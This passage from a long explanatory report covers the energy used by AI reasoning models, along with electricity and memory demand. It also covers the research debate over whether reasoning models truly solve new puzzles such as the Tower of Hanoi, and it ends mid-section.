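Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Where Does the Energy Go?*. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on two of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, one problem at a time. On AIME problems, the model wrote 10,506 tokens with thinking on and 5,991 with thinking off, or 75% more. On the easier MATH-500 set, it wrote 21% more with thinking on. Energy per token differed by less than 1%, so thinking multiplied total energy use by about 1.8 on AIME and 1.2 on MATH-500.

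Late tokens took no more energy than early ones here because there was only one user. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up about 54 GB at 2 bytes each. Even if the model's cache were as large per token as Llama's, a 10,500-token trace would add only 3.4 GB to each pass by the end. The GPUs also had spare memory, so the growing cache didn't push out any other requests.

Another reason the factors are small is that the model still wrote a lot with thinking off. A model that uses almost 6,000 tokens on a problem is clearly still working it out, but in its answer instead of in a separate trace.

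Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found a much larger gap when they compared graduate-level science questions, with reasoning on, to ordinary chat with reasoning off. Across the models they tested for each task, an answer to a science question took 4,625 joules on average (1.3 Wh) and a chat reply took 184 joules (0.05 Wh), a factor of 25. For Qwen 3 32B, which did both tasks, the factor was 23:

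| Qwen 3 32B | Chat, reasoning off | Science questions, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens written | 627 | 7,035 |
| Most requests served at once | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token with 128 requests | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token with the most requests | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The model wrote 11.2 times as many tokens. With the same number of requests, each token used 1.5 times as much energy because the caches were longer. The smaller maximum batch raised the energy per token by another factor of 1.4, so the total increase was about 23 times (11.2 × 1.5 × 1.4). Part of this increase comes from the questions, since a hard science question would probably need a longer answer than a casual chat even with thinking off.

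The figure most often quoted in the press comes from the AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that the project gave 40 open models the same 1,000 prompts, and that models with reasoning on used 30 times as much energy on average as models that had it switched off or could not reason. An earlier version of the story, Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), gave the average as 100 times, so both numbers are in circulation.

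The increase varied widely between models. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 50 to 7,626 Wh for the 1,000 prompts, about 150 times as much. One of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models went from 18 to 9,462 Wh, more than 500 times as much. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model used 5,313 Wh at low effort and 8,504 Wh at high effort, only 1.6 times as much, but low effort still includes some reasoning.

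Such large factors are possible when the answer without reasoning is very short. Some of the prompts were simple questions, such as which team won the Super Bowl in a particular year. A trace of 1,000 tokens takes about the same amount of computing whether the answer is short or long, but it makes the output 101 times as long when added to an answer of 10 tokens and three times as long when added to a worked solution of 500 tokens.

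| Study | Comparison | Requests served | Equipment metered | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | One model on MATH-500 | One at a time | Whole server | 1.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | One model on AIME | One at a time | Whole server | 1.8 |
| Yang and Armour | 44 same-model pairs on seven benchmarks | Many together | GPUs | 3.7 |
| Chung and colleagues | One model on two different tasks | Many together | GPUs | 23 |
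| Chung and colleagues | Averages over models on two different tasks | Many together | GPUs | 25 |
| AI Energy Score | Averages over partly different models, same prompts | One at a time | GPUs | 30 |

Of these, Yang and Armour's factor of 3.7 is the best estimate of the effect of turning on thinking for fairly demanding work, because the model and the questions stay the same and the machine is busy. The factor would probably be higher without the output limits. For someone who uses a reasoning model to look up a fact, it could well be 100.

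Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a small test on consumer hardware, reports that a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters used about ten times as much energy per prompt as models of similar design, because its thinking mode is on by default. The test can't show how much energy the Qwen model would have used with thinking off, but it does show that a small model doesn't necessarily use little energy. Similarly, SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, used 12,791 Wh per 1,000 prompts on the AI Energy Score leaderboard, more than the much larger Phi-4.

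Chung and colleagues criticise the AI Energy Score for running one request at a time, which leaves the GPU underused and inflates the energy per answer. The effect can be large. Luo and colleagues' AIME answers with thinking on took 87 Wh each, or about 30 joules per token. When the same machine served 16 chat requests per second, it used 0.92 joules per token. At that rate a 10,506-token answer would take 2.7 Wh, though in practice it would take more because long traces fill the memory. Running one request at a time wastes energy on short and long answers alike, so it doesn't inflate the factor between them. If anything, it makes the factor smaller, because long traces reduce efficiency more on a full machine than on one handling a single request.

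The choice of which parts to meter also changes the measured watt-hours much more than the ratio between thinking on and thinking off. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the GPUs used only 55–59% of the server's energy, so metering them alone would have missed the 41–45% used by the processors, fans, power supplies and other parts. Even the full server figure leaves out the building's cooling. The GPUs' share was about 59% in both modes, so the ratio would have been about the same whether researchers metered the GPUs or the whole server.

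### When extra tokens stop buying right answers

A trace that uses four times as much energy may still be worthwhile if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. To take this into account, researchers divide the energy by the number of right answers:

$$\text{energy per right answer} = \frac{\text{energy per question}}{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}$$

Vellaisamy and colleagues limited traces to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on an H100, one question at a time:

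| Questions | Limit on the trace | Right answers | Energy per question | Energy per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64 | 26.0% | 317 J | 1,218 J |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 39.0% | 1,025 J | 2,627 J |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | 68.8% | 2,351 J | 3,417 J |
| ARC Challenge | 64 | 90.0% | 273 J | 303 J |
| ARC Challenge | 256 | 93.7% | 950 J | 1,014 J |
| ARC Challenge | 1,024 | 94.0% | 1,170 J | 1,245 J |

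On the school science questions of ARC Challenge, extra tokens soon made little difference. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens produced one more right answer out of 300 and used another 66,000 joules, or 18 Wh. The model already got 90% right with hardly any written reasoning, much like the older model Lanham and colleagues tested on the same kind of question.

On MATH-500, the average energy per right answer (last column) also rises with every increase in the token limit. But raising the limit from 64 to 256 tokens took about 5,400 joules for each additional right answer, while raising it from 256 to 1,024 took only about 4,500. The average still rose because the first 26% of answers, presumably to the easiest problems, had taken so little energy.

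Energy per right answer also doesn't count the harm that wrong answers do. By this measure, the best token limit for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 is 64, at which the model gets 74% of the problems wrong. Across the three models and two sets of questions, the 1,024-token limit always gave the most right answers but never the most per joule. Yang and Armour report scores and energy separately in their main results because a ratio can favour models that use little energy but perform badly.

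A limit of 1,024 tokens is also far below what current reasoning models use on hard problems. When Yang and Armour raised the limit for their four models beyond 32,000 tokens, scores on the 2026 AIME rose by 7 to 25 points, and the models used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. When the limit doubled for the final time, Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning used 1 Wh for each additional point, while GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used 239 Wh. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last of the four at 32,000 tokens but first at the highest limit. These differences mean that no single trace length is right for every model, even on the same problems.

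The choice of model can affect energy use more than the length of the trace does. Among the set-ups that solved at least 80% of AIME problems, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 Wh for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort to 50 Wh for GLM-4.7 with thinking on. The two ran on different hardware, but they also differ in how much of the network they use. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion and GLM-4.7 about 32 billion. Token counts don't reflect such differences between models. Yang and Armour found two models that wrote almost the same number of tokens with thinking off, on the same GPU, yet differed in energy use by a factor of 23.

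In each of the three hardware groups, the model with the highest average score had thinking on. But every group also had a model with thinking off that scored within five points of it and used between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. A better model can also score higher without thinking than another model does with it. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 79.5 with thinking off and used 49 Wh for a typical benchmark run, while IBM's Granite-4.2-30b scored 77.6 with thinking on and used 1,307 Wh.

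If a program can check the answers, an operator can save thinking for the questions that need it. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of programming tasks without thinking, and thinking takes 3.7 times as much energy. The operator runs every task without thinking, tests the code, and repeats only the 30% that fail with thinking on. The average energy per task is then

$$1 + 0.3 \times 3.7 \approx 2.1$$

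times that of a run without thinking, instead of 3.7 times. Without a reliable check, the operator wouldn't know which 30% to repeat.

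## What does reasoning add to total electricity and hardware demand?

The energy measurements so far come from open-weight models. Many people instead use closed services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose operators publish little about their electricity use. Any estimate of the total electricity used for reasoning therefore depends on guesses about how those services run.

### Estimating the energy of a closed service

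Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated the energy of an answer from the power a busy server draws and the number of tokens it writes per second for all its users together:

$$E = \frac{\text{PUE}}{3.6} \times \frac{P \times L}{T}$$

Here $P$ is the server's power in kilowatts, $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $T$ is the server's output in tokens per second. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the building's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers, so it accounts for cooling and losses. Dividing by 3.6 turns kilojoules into watt-hours.

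Take a server that draws 7.1 kilowatts and writes 2,500 tokens per second, in a building with a PUE of 1.2. An answer of 300 tokens then needs

$$\frac{1.2}{3.6} \times \frac{7.1 \times 300}{2{,}500} \approx 0.28\ \text{Wh}$$

Nobody outside the companies knows the right values for a closed service. The team therefore used three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1, and drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE. For answers with a median length of 300 tokens, the median energy was 0.31 Wh, and half of the estimates fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For answers with a median of 5,000 tokens, which stand for reasoning models and long agent tasks, the median was 3.91 Wh. (An earlier version of the paper gave 0.34 and 4.32 Wh, and some reports still quote those figures.)

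Oviedo and colleagues estimate that the long answers use only 13 times as much energy as the shorter ones, despite having about 17 times as many tokens. This estimate is probably too low. They had benchmark speeds only for answers of up to about 4,000 tokens and assumed that longer answers would run at the highest speed measured. But in those benchmarks, Llama 3.1 405B slowed from 4,572 tokens per second with 2,048-token outputs to 2,911 with 4,096-token outputs. Yang and Armour's measurements also show that late tokens use several times as much energy as early ones. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that their method likely underestimates the energy used by very long answers.

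The factor of 13 lies between the 3.7-fold increase that Yang and Armour measured and the 25-fold gap that Chung and colleagues found between two different tasks. But it follows mostly from the two answer lengths that the team chose, so it doesn't independently confirm either result.

### A billion queries a day

Oviedo and colleagues then estimated the daily electricity of a service that answers a billion queries. One gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours.

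| Queries | Current efficiency | With modest improvements |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 0.73 GWh | 0.33 GWh |
| One in ten long | 1.7 GWh | 0.8 GWh |

Multiplying the median of 0.31 Wh by a billion gives 0.31 GWh, less than half of the 0.73 GWh in the table. The median understates the total because a few long answers use far more energy than the rest. If three answers use 0.1, 0.3 and 1.3 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh but the average is 0.57 Wh. The simulation assumes a similarly lopsided spread of answer lengths, and the three models also differ in energy use per token.

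The team also multiplied the total by 1.31 to cover servers that sit partly idle when demand dips (8%), the network between servers (10%) and spare machines (10%). Without that factor, the average ordinary query takes about 0.56 Wh.

In the mixed case, the 900 million ordinary queries use about 0.66 GWh, and the 100 million long ones use the remaining 1.04 GWh, or more than 10 Wh each. A tenth of the queries therefore use about 60% of the electricity.

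The result depends heavily on the share of long queries. The team chose a tenth so that long answers would make up roughly half of all tokens, as they do on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. But with the lengths it assumed, long answers would make up about 65% of tokens. They would make up half if only about 6% of queries were long, and the total would then be about 1.3 GWh. If half of all queries were long, the total would be about 5.6 GWh. Many products now produce a trace by default, which raises the share, but plenty of those traces are much shorter than 5,000 tokens.

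### What the companies' own figures leave out

Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh, based on measurements across its own machines. Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference* that the AI chips accounted for only 58% of that energy. The rest went to ordinary processors, memory, spare capacity and the building. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query but didn't explain how the company arrived at it.

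Both figures are close to 0.31 Wh, but this only weakly supports the estimate because neither company gave the length of the answers or the mix of models. Google's figure is a median, so we can't use it to work out how many prompts used reasoning or how much energy those took. If 90 of 100 prompts used 0.24 Wh and the other ten, with long traces, used 4 Wh each, the median would be 0.24 Wh and the average 0.62 Wh. The median would be the same if those ten prompts used 40 Wh each.

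Other estimates have a similar gap. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates each closed model's energy per token from open models with similar performance. It then compares all models at the same number of tokens, so a model that writes traces ten times as long as another's can appear equally efficient.

Oviedo and colleagues, whose study was later published in *Joule*, all work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and benefits if people consider their energy use modest. The paper discloses this, and it uses open models and public benchmarks, so others can check its numbers. Its reassuring comparisons still deserve some care, because its estimate of about 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) a year for ten billion queries a day assumes the efficiency improvements and no long queries. If a tenth of the queries are long and the improvements aren't made, the same method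 gives 6.2 TWh.

### The electricity that goes into training

Training a reasoning model also uses electricity, because the model has to generate many reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the electricity used to train Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model comes in an ordinary version and a reasoning version, built on the same base. The further training specific to the reasoning version took 98,464 kWh, about 17 times the 5,659 kWh for the ordinary version. Generating reasoning traces accounted for 87% of the electricity used in the reasoning version's further training. The traces averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the network spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for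 them.

The shared base model took 1,514,671 kWh. Adding the later training to it gives

$$\frac{1{,}514{,}671 + 98{,}464}{1{,}514{,}671 + 5{,}659} \approx 1.06$$

so the finished reasoning model took only about 6% more electricity than the ordinary one. The true difference between a reasoning model and one with no reasoning training at all is harder to pin down, because the shared base already includes a stage of training on worked-out reasoning. The team kept this stage for both versions because it improved the ordinary model's mathematics and programming.

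These figures also cover only the final runs. Experiments, failed runs and other development took 82% of the project's GPU hours, and 91–93% of those spent on reinforcement learning. With development included, reinforcement learning used about 17% of the project's GPU hours, not counting a separate supercomputer that produced training data. So reasoning probably added a good deal more to the project than the 6% suggests.

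Morrison and colleagues estimate that the whole project used about 12.3 GWh, which a service like the one in the mixed scenario would use in about a week. The comparison is rough, since companies with larger models use far more electricity for training, and most developers don't report how much their later training stages use. But for a popular model, generating traces for users will soon take more electricity than generating them in training did, unless the company keeps retraining it.

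### Reasoning within data-centre demand

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's total and 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts their consumption at 155 TWh, less than a third of the total for all data centres.

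The IEA's central projection is that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, including about 465 TWh in AI-focused centres. It also models cases with faster AI adoption, slower adoption, and greater efficiency. Ritchie reports that the high and low cases for 2030 are within about 100 TWh of the central one, so the range is roughly 850 to 1,050 TWh. The cases differ much more after 2030.

No official figure shows how much electricity or hardware demand comes from reasoning. The IEA's projections could not easily provide one, because its model starts from how many servers manufacturers ship, not how people use them. IEA (2026) also notes that none of the companies that published per-query figures have said how they will divide their new capacity among training, video, agents and other uses.

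Ordinary chat can account for only a small share of data-centre electricity, according to an IEA calculation. Ten billion queries a day, about four times what ChatGPT handled in mid-2025, would use about 3.65 TWh a year at a generous 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of all data-centre electricity and about 2% of the AI-focused part.

Long traces raise this figure but do not make it dominant. Ten billion long answers a day would use 38 TWh a year at about 10.4 Wh each, the average implied by Oviedo and colleagues' mixed scenario. That is about a quarter of what AI-focused centres used in 2025, and ten billion a day is far more than chat users plausibly requested that year. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the centres' electricity went to uses other than answering people in chat.

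Some of the electricity goes to agents, programs in which a model plans a task, uses tools and calls itself repeatedly. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) attributes the growth the IEA projects to such new uses, not to simple text. The IEA estimates that a task of four to six model calls with reasoning turned on uses about 50 Wh, counting only the GPUs. A billion of those tasks a day would use about 18 TWh a year.

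The 50 Wh figure is rough. It is based on the AI Energy Score's tests, which run one request at a time, so a busy service would use considerably less. But a long programming session can involve many more than six calls. Some of an agent's energy also goes to reading files, search results and its own earlier work rather than to reasoning. Mytton suggests measuring energy per completed task, which would count all of this together and also reflect the energy saved when a reasoning trace prevents several failed attempts.

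### Memory and chips

Reasoning increases demand for hardware as well as electricity. A long trace fills memory with its KV cache, so a company needs more servers to give long answers to the same number of people. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked close to the processor so that it can read them quickly. The IEA reports that the leading GPU systems had less than 150 GB of this memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 GB by 2027.

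Memory manufacturers could not meet demand. High-bandwidth memory takes three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as conventional memory. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose about tenfold, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks' by late 2025. A new factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

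Reasoning is only one cause of the demand for fast memory. Every large model needs it to hold its weights, and training needs it too. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how much less memory the industry would buy if models wrote shorter traces.

The shortage also limits electricity use. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that manufacturers can make enough high-bandwidth memory for about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, which is close to the IEA's central case. This limit, together with waits of five years for gas turbines and up to ten for grid connections, helps explain why the projections for 2030 differ so little.

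Memory, rather than arithmetic, often limits how fast chips write tokens, and chip designers are responding. Oviedo and colleagues cite custom chips that write about 5 to 20 times as many tokens per second per watt, partly because they handle memory better. The team did not include gains of this size in its main estimates. An operator can also use one group of machines to read prompts and another to write answers, so that each group suits its job. Published tests of this arrangement found 1.4 to 2.3 times the output.

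For ordinary GPUs, a faster chip saves less energy than its speed suggests. In one benchmark, Nvidia's B200 generated 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per second as the H100, but it also draws more power. Its generation's peak arithmetic speed per watt is only 47–82% higher at the same numerical precision.

### Savings against growth in use

The total electricity for answering queries is a product of three things:

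$$\text{electricity} = \text{queries} \times \text{tokens per query} \times \text{energy per token}$$

Better chips reduce the last factor, and effort settings and routers can reduce the second. An effort setting adjusts how much the model thinks, and a router sends each query to a model or mode that suits its difficulty. A router can also reduce the last factor by choosing a smaller model.

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that turning reasoning off where it isn't needed cuts a query's energy use by a factor of five or more. They also cite a method that trains models to control the length of their reasoning traces, which cut token use by up to 40% with little loss of accuracy. In another study, a router kept 97% of answer quality at a quarter to half of the cost.

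The total saving depends on how many traces are unnecessary. Suppose that half of the long queries in the mixed scenario don't need a trace, and that a router identifies them all. The 50 million queries that still need traces use 0.52 GWh, and the other 50 million now use 0.04 GWh. The daily total falls from 1.7 to about 1.2 GWh, a saving of more than a quarter. A real router would skip some traces that were needed and run some that weren't, because it has to judge how hard a question is before it is answered. A wrong answer may also lead the user to ask again.

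Companies may also have little reason to choose the cheapest option that works. The IEA observes that competition and users' expectations favour more capable models than a task requires. Many users will leave the effort setting at the company's default, so the choice of default matters more than whether users can change it.

Oviedo and colleagues calculate that improvements to models, software and hardware could together cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. They also note that past forecasts have overestimated computing's electricity use. According to a 1999 forecast, the internet could use half of the American electricity supply by 2010, but data centres used only about 2% that year. A 2015 forecast put data centres' use at 8,000 TWh a year by 2030, while the paper gives a current estimate of 600–800 TWh. The IEA's 950 TWh is above that range but far below 8,000.

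Efficiency gains have not reduced total electricity use. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year in recent years, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If both figures hold for that year, these centres' workload, including training, must have grown about fifteenfold or more. Lower costs cause some of this growth, an effect known as the Jevons paradox or rebound effect. When reasoning traces are cheaper, companies can use reasoning for more requests, allow longer traces and run more agents.

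The IEA's high-efficiency case gives an idea of how much electricity better technology might save. It assumes the same demand for AI services as the central case, but with smaller and more efficient models. Its total for 2030 is within about 100 TWh of the central figure. That difference is a large amount of electricity, but data centres would still use far more than they did in 2025.

Shorter reasoning traces may save less electricity over the next year or two than per-query calculations suggest. If companies run every AI server they can get, they will probably use the capacity freed by a more efficient model for other work, so the main benefit would be more answers from the same machines. For electricity use to fall, demand would have to grow more slowly than efficiency, or companies would have to build fewer data centres.

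## Do reasoning models solve new problems or repeat learned patterns?

A long trace justifies the electricity it uses if it lets a model solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. Exam scores are weak evidence of this, because the training data may contain the questions or close copies of them. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but the models in the study scored lower. Perhaps the 2024 questions had been on the web for longer and were more likely to be in the training data.

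Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could adjust, and found that the models fail completely beyond a certain size. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes one reader who took this to mean that the models "just memorize patterns really well". The paper's own claims are more cautious, and researchers have argued ever since about what its results show.

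### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, $N$ disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move all the others out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

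$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

The rules of the Tower of Hanoi stay the same as disks are added, but the shortest solution grows from 7 moves with 3 disks to 255 with 8 and 32,767 with 15.

In Checker Jumping, $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers sit in a row with one gap between the colours, which have to swap sides in $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

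Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on to the same model with thinking off, and DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a program checked every move.

The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at 7 or 8 disks.

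Traces grew longer as the puzzles got larger, but near the point of collapse they became shorter, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini. The team also checked the attempted solutions inside Claude's traces. On small puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it found the correct solution late, and on large ones it never found one.

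Two further results are harder to explain. The model's accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt and it only had to follow the steps. And Claude nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, usually making an illegal move after about four legal ones. The team suggests that the web has few worked examples of River Crossing with three or more pairs, so the models may not have seen many in training. If so, familiarity with the puzzle mattered more than the length of the solution, but nobody checked the training data.

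### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the experiments measured how much text the models could output. According to The Decoder, Lawsen has since said that the paper was a joke full of errors. Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to a revised version, the first wrongly assumed that models write out the full list of moves again at every step. The first version also confused 5 tokens per move with 10.

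Some of its objections are still valid. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes some 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. The limit allows solutions for up to 12 disks, which take about 41,000 tokens, but 13 disks take about 82,000. Failures with 13 or more disks therefore can't be used to judge reasoning, and Apple's revised paper leaves them out. But output limits can't explain the failures with 8 disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens and the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 moves.

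The objection to River Crossing is more embarrassing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Apple had penalized the models for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. The revised paper stops at five pairs. Apple's researchers reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists.

Lawsen also had several models write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks and, from a small number of trials, reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawrence Chan of METR responded to the Apple paper in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. According to The Decoder, Chan thinks a model shows good judgement when it declines to write out thousands of error-prone moves and offers code instead, and asks why anyone should test a model without the tools that products give it. *A Comment On "The Illusion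 of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) likewise calls the collapse an "agentic gap".

Shojaee and colleagues answer that the training data very likely contains standard programs for these puzzles, so a model that writes one may only be recalling it. That is fair, but it also changes what their test measures. If a model already knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi, a failure at 8 disks shows that it can't follow a familiar method for 255 moves without a mistake, not that it can't solve new problems.

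### How small errors add up

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden change in how the model works. If each move is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is $p^{\,2^N-1}$. Each extra disk roughly doubles the exponent. With $p = 0.999$:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
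| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results, however. A first error after about 40 moves implies that roughly one move in 40 is wrong. At that rate, Claude would have solved only about 46% of the 5-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. It also made its first error within 50 moves on 12-disk puzzles and after more than 100 moves on 10-disk puzzles. So Claude became less reliable per move as the puzzle grew, even at the start of the solution.

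Randomness in choosing tokens isn't the main cause either. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 8 disks when it was made to always pick the most likely token, whereas with random choice it still solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write its Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, starting each stage from the current position. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they began to struggle at 4 disks, often making legal moves that shifted the same disks back and forth.

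The same study found the opposite on River Crossing. When given only solvable cases, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. That task is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same trip 99 times out and 98 times back. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the original charts, which plotted accuracy against it, are hard to interpret for this puzzle.

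### Models that stop before they fail

Some of the failures may not have been attempts at all. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all short enough to fit within the output limits. A panel of language models then read the traces and separated the runs in which a model abandoned the task, saying it was too long, from those in which it tried and got the answer wrong:

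| Model | Share of failures where it abandoned the task |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models at the top are the reasoning models that Apple compared with their ordinary counterparts. Abandoning attempts would also explain why traces got shorter on the largest puzzles. The match isn't exact, because Apple analysed only answers that contained a list of moves, and some abandoned attempts would have had none.

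Igbinedion and colleagues call the behaviour "context anxiety" and attribute it to poor estimates of length. Models that wrote that a task was too long overestimated the tokens involved by about 24%, while the others underestimated them by 19%. But the models gave these estimates after finishing, so the estimates can't show that overestimating made them stop. A model may also write in its trace that a task is too long but stop for a different reason.

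Retraining provides better evidence. The team trained a model on successful traces without complaints about length, which cut the complaints by more than half. The model also solved more puzzles than one trained on all the successful traces, so it hadn't just learned not to mention length, and at least some of the earlier failures were not due to lack of ability. This explanation accounts for few of the failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because about nine in ten or more of those were genuine attempts.

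### The puzzles in 2026

Newer models get further but still fail as puzzles get harder. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. GPT-5 Pro failed there but was the only model to solve logic formulas up to level 6, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the only one to solve a Rubik's Cube at level 6.

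The team takes this unevenness, and the suddenness of the failures, as signs that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. The unevenness is reasonable evidence for this, but the suddenness isn't, because the paper's own formula for compounding errors predicts a sharp drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. The study also kept the token budget fixed as the puzzles grew and counted unfinished answers as failures, so output limits could still explain some of the failures.

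Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, separate planning from execution. They put the best strategy in the prompt and had the model make one move per call, seeing only the current position, so that earlier text could not confuse it. For the Tower of Hanoi this works well. *LEAD* reports error rates of at most 8% on any step for o4-mini with up to 12 disks, and repeated votes can remove most such errors. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, the majority of three independent votes is wrong only about 0.03% of the time:

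$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a similar method to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

Voting fails on steps that a model gets wrong more often than right. If it errs 60% of the time, the majority of three votes is wrong 65% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in Checker Jumping. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini succeeded in 16% of runs with voting. Success rose to 56% when the researchers had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed. With this method, GPT-5.2 set to low effort solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs.

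The hard steps differed from one model to another, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain them. For a program that followed the strategy in the prompt, they would be no harder than the other steps. The models apparently follow it less consistently, and some positions repeatedly lead them to the same wrong move. Neither this paper nor the one by Utsho and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or other models released since the summer of 2026.

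### Moving away from the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks have trouble with cases unlike their training data. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he sees the collapse as an instance of this weakness. To test this properly, researchers have to know what the training data contains, and for large models nobody outside the companies that build them knows.

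Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, therefore trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another moves the letters along by one position. Applying both to ABCD gives NOPQ and then QNOP. The researchers then tested the models on unseen combinations of operations, strings of a different length, and prompts in a different format.

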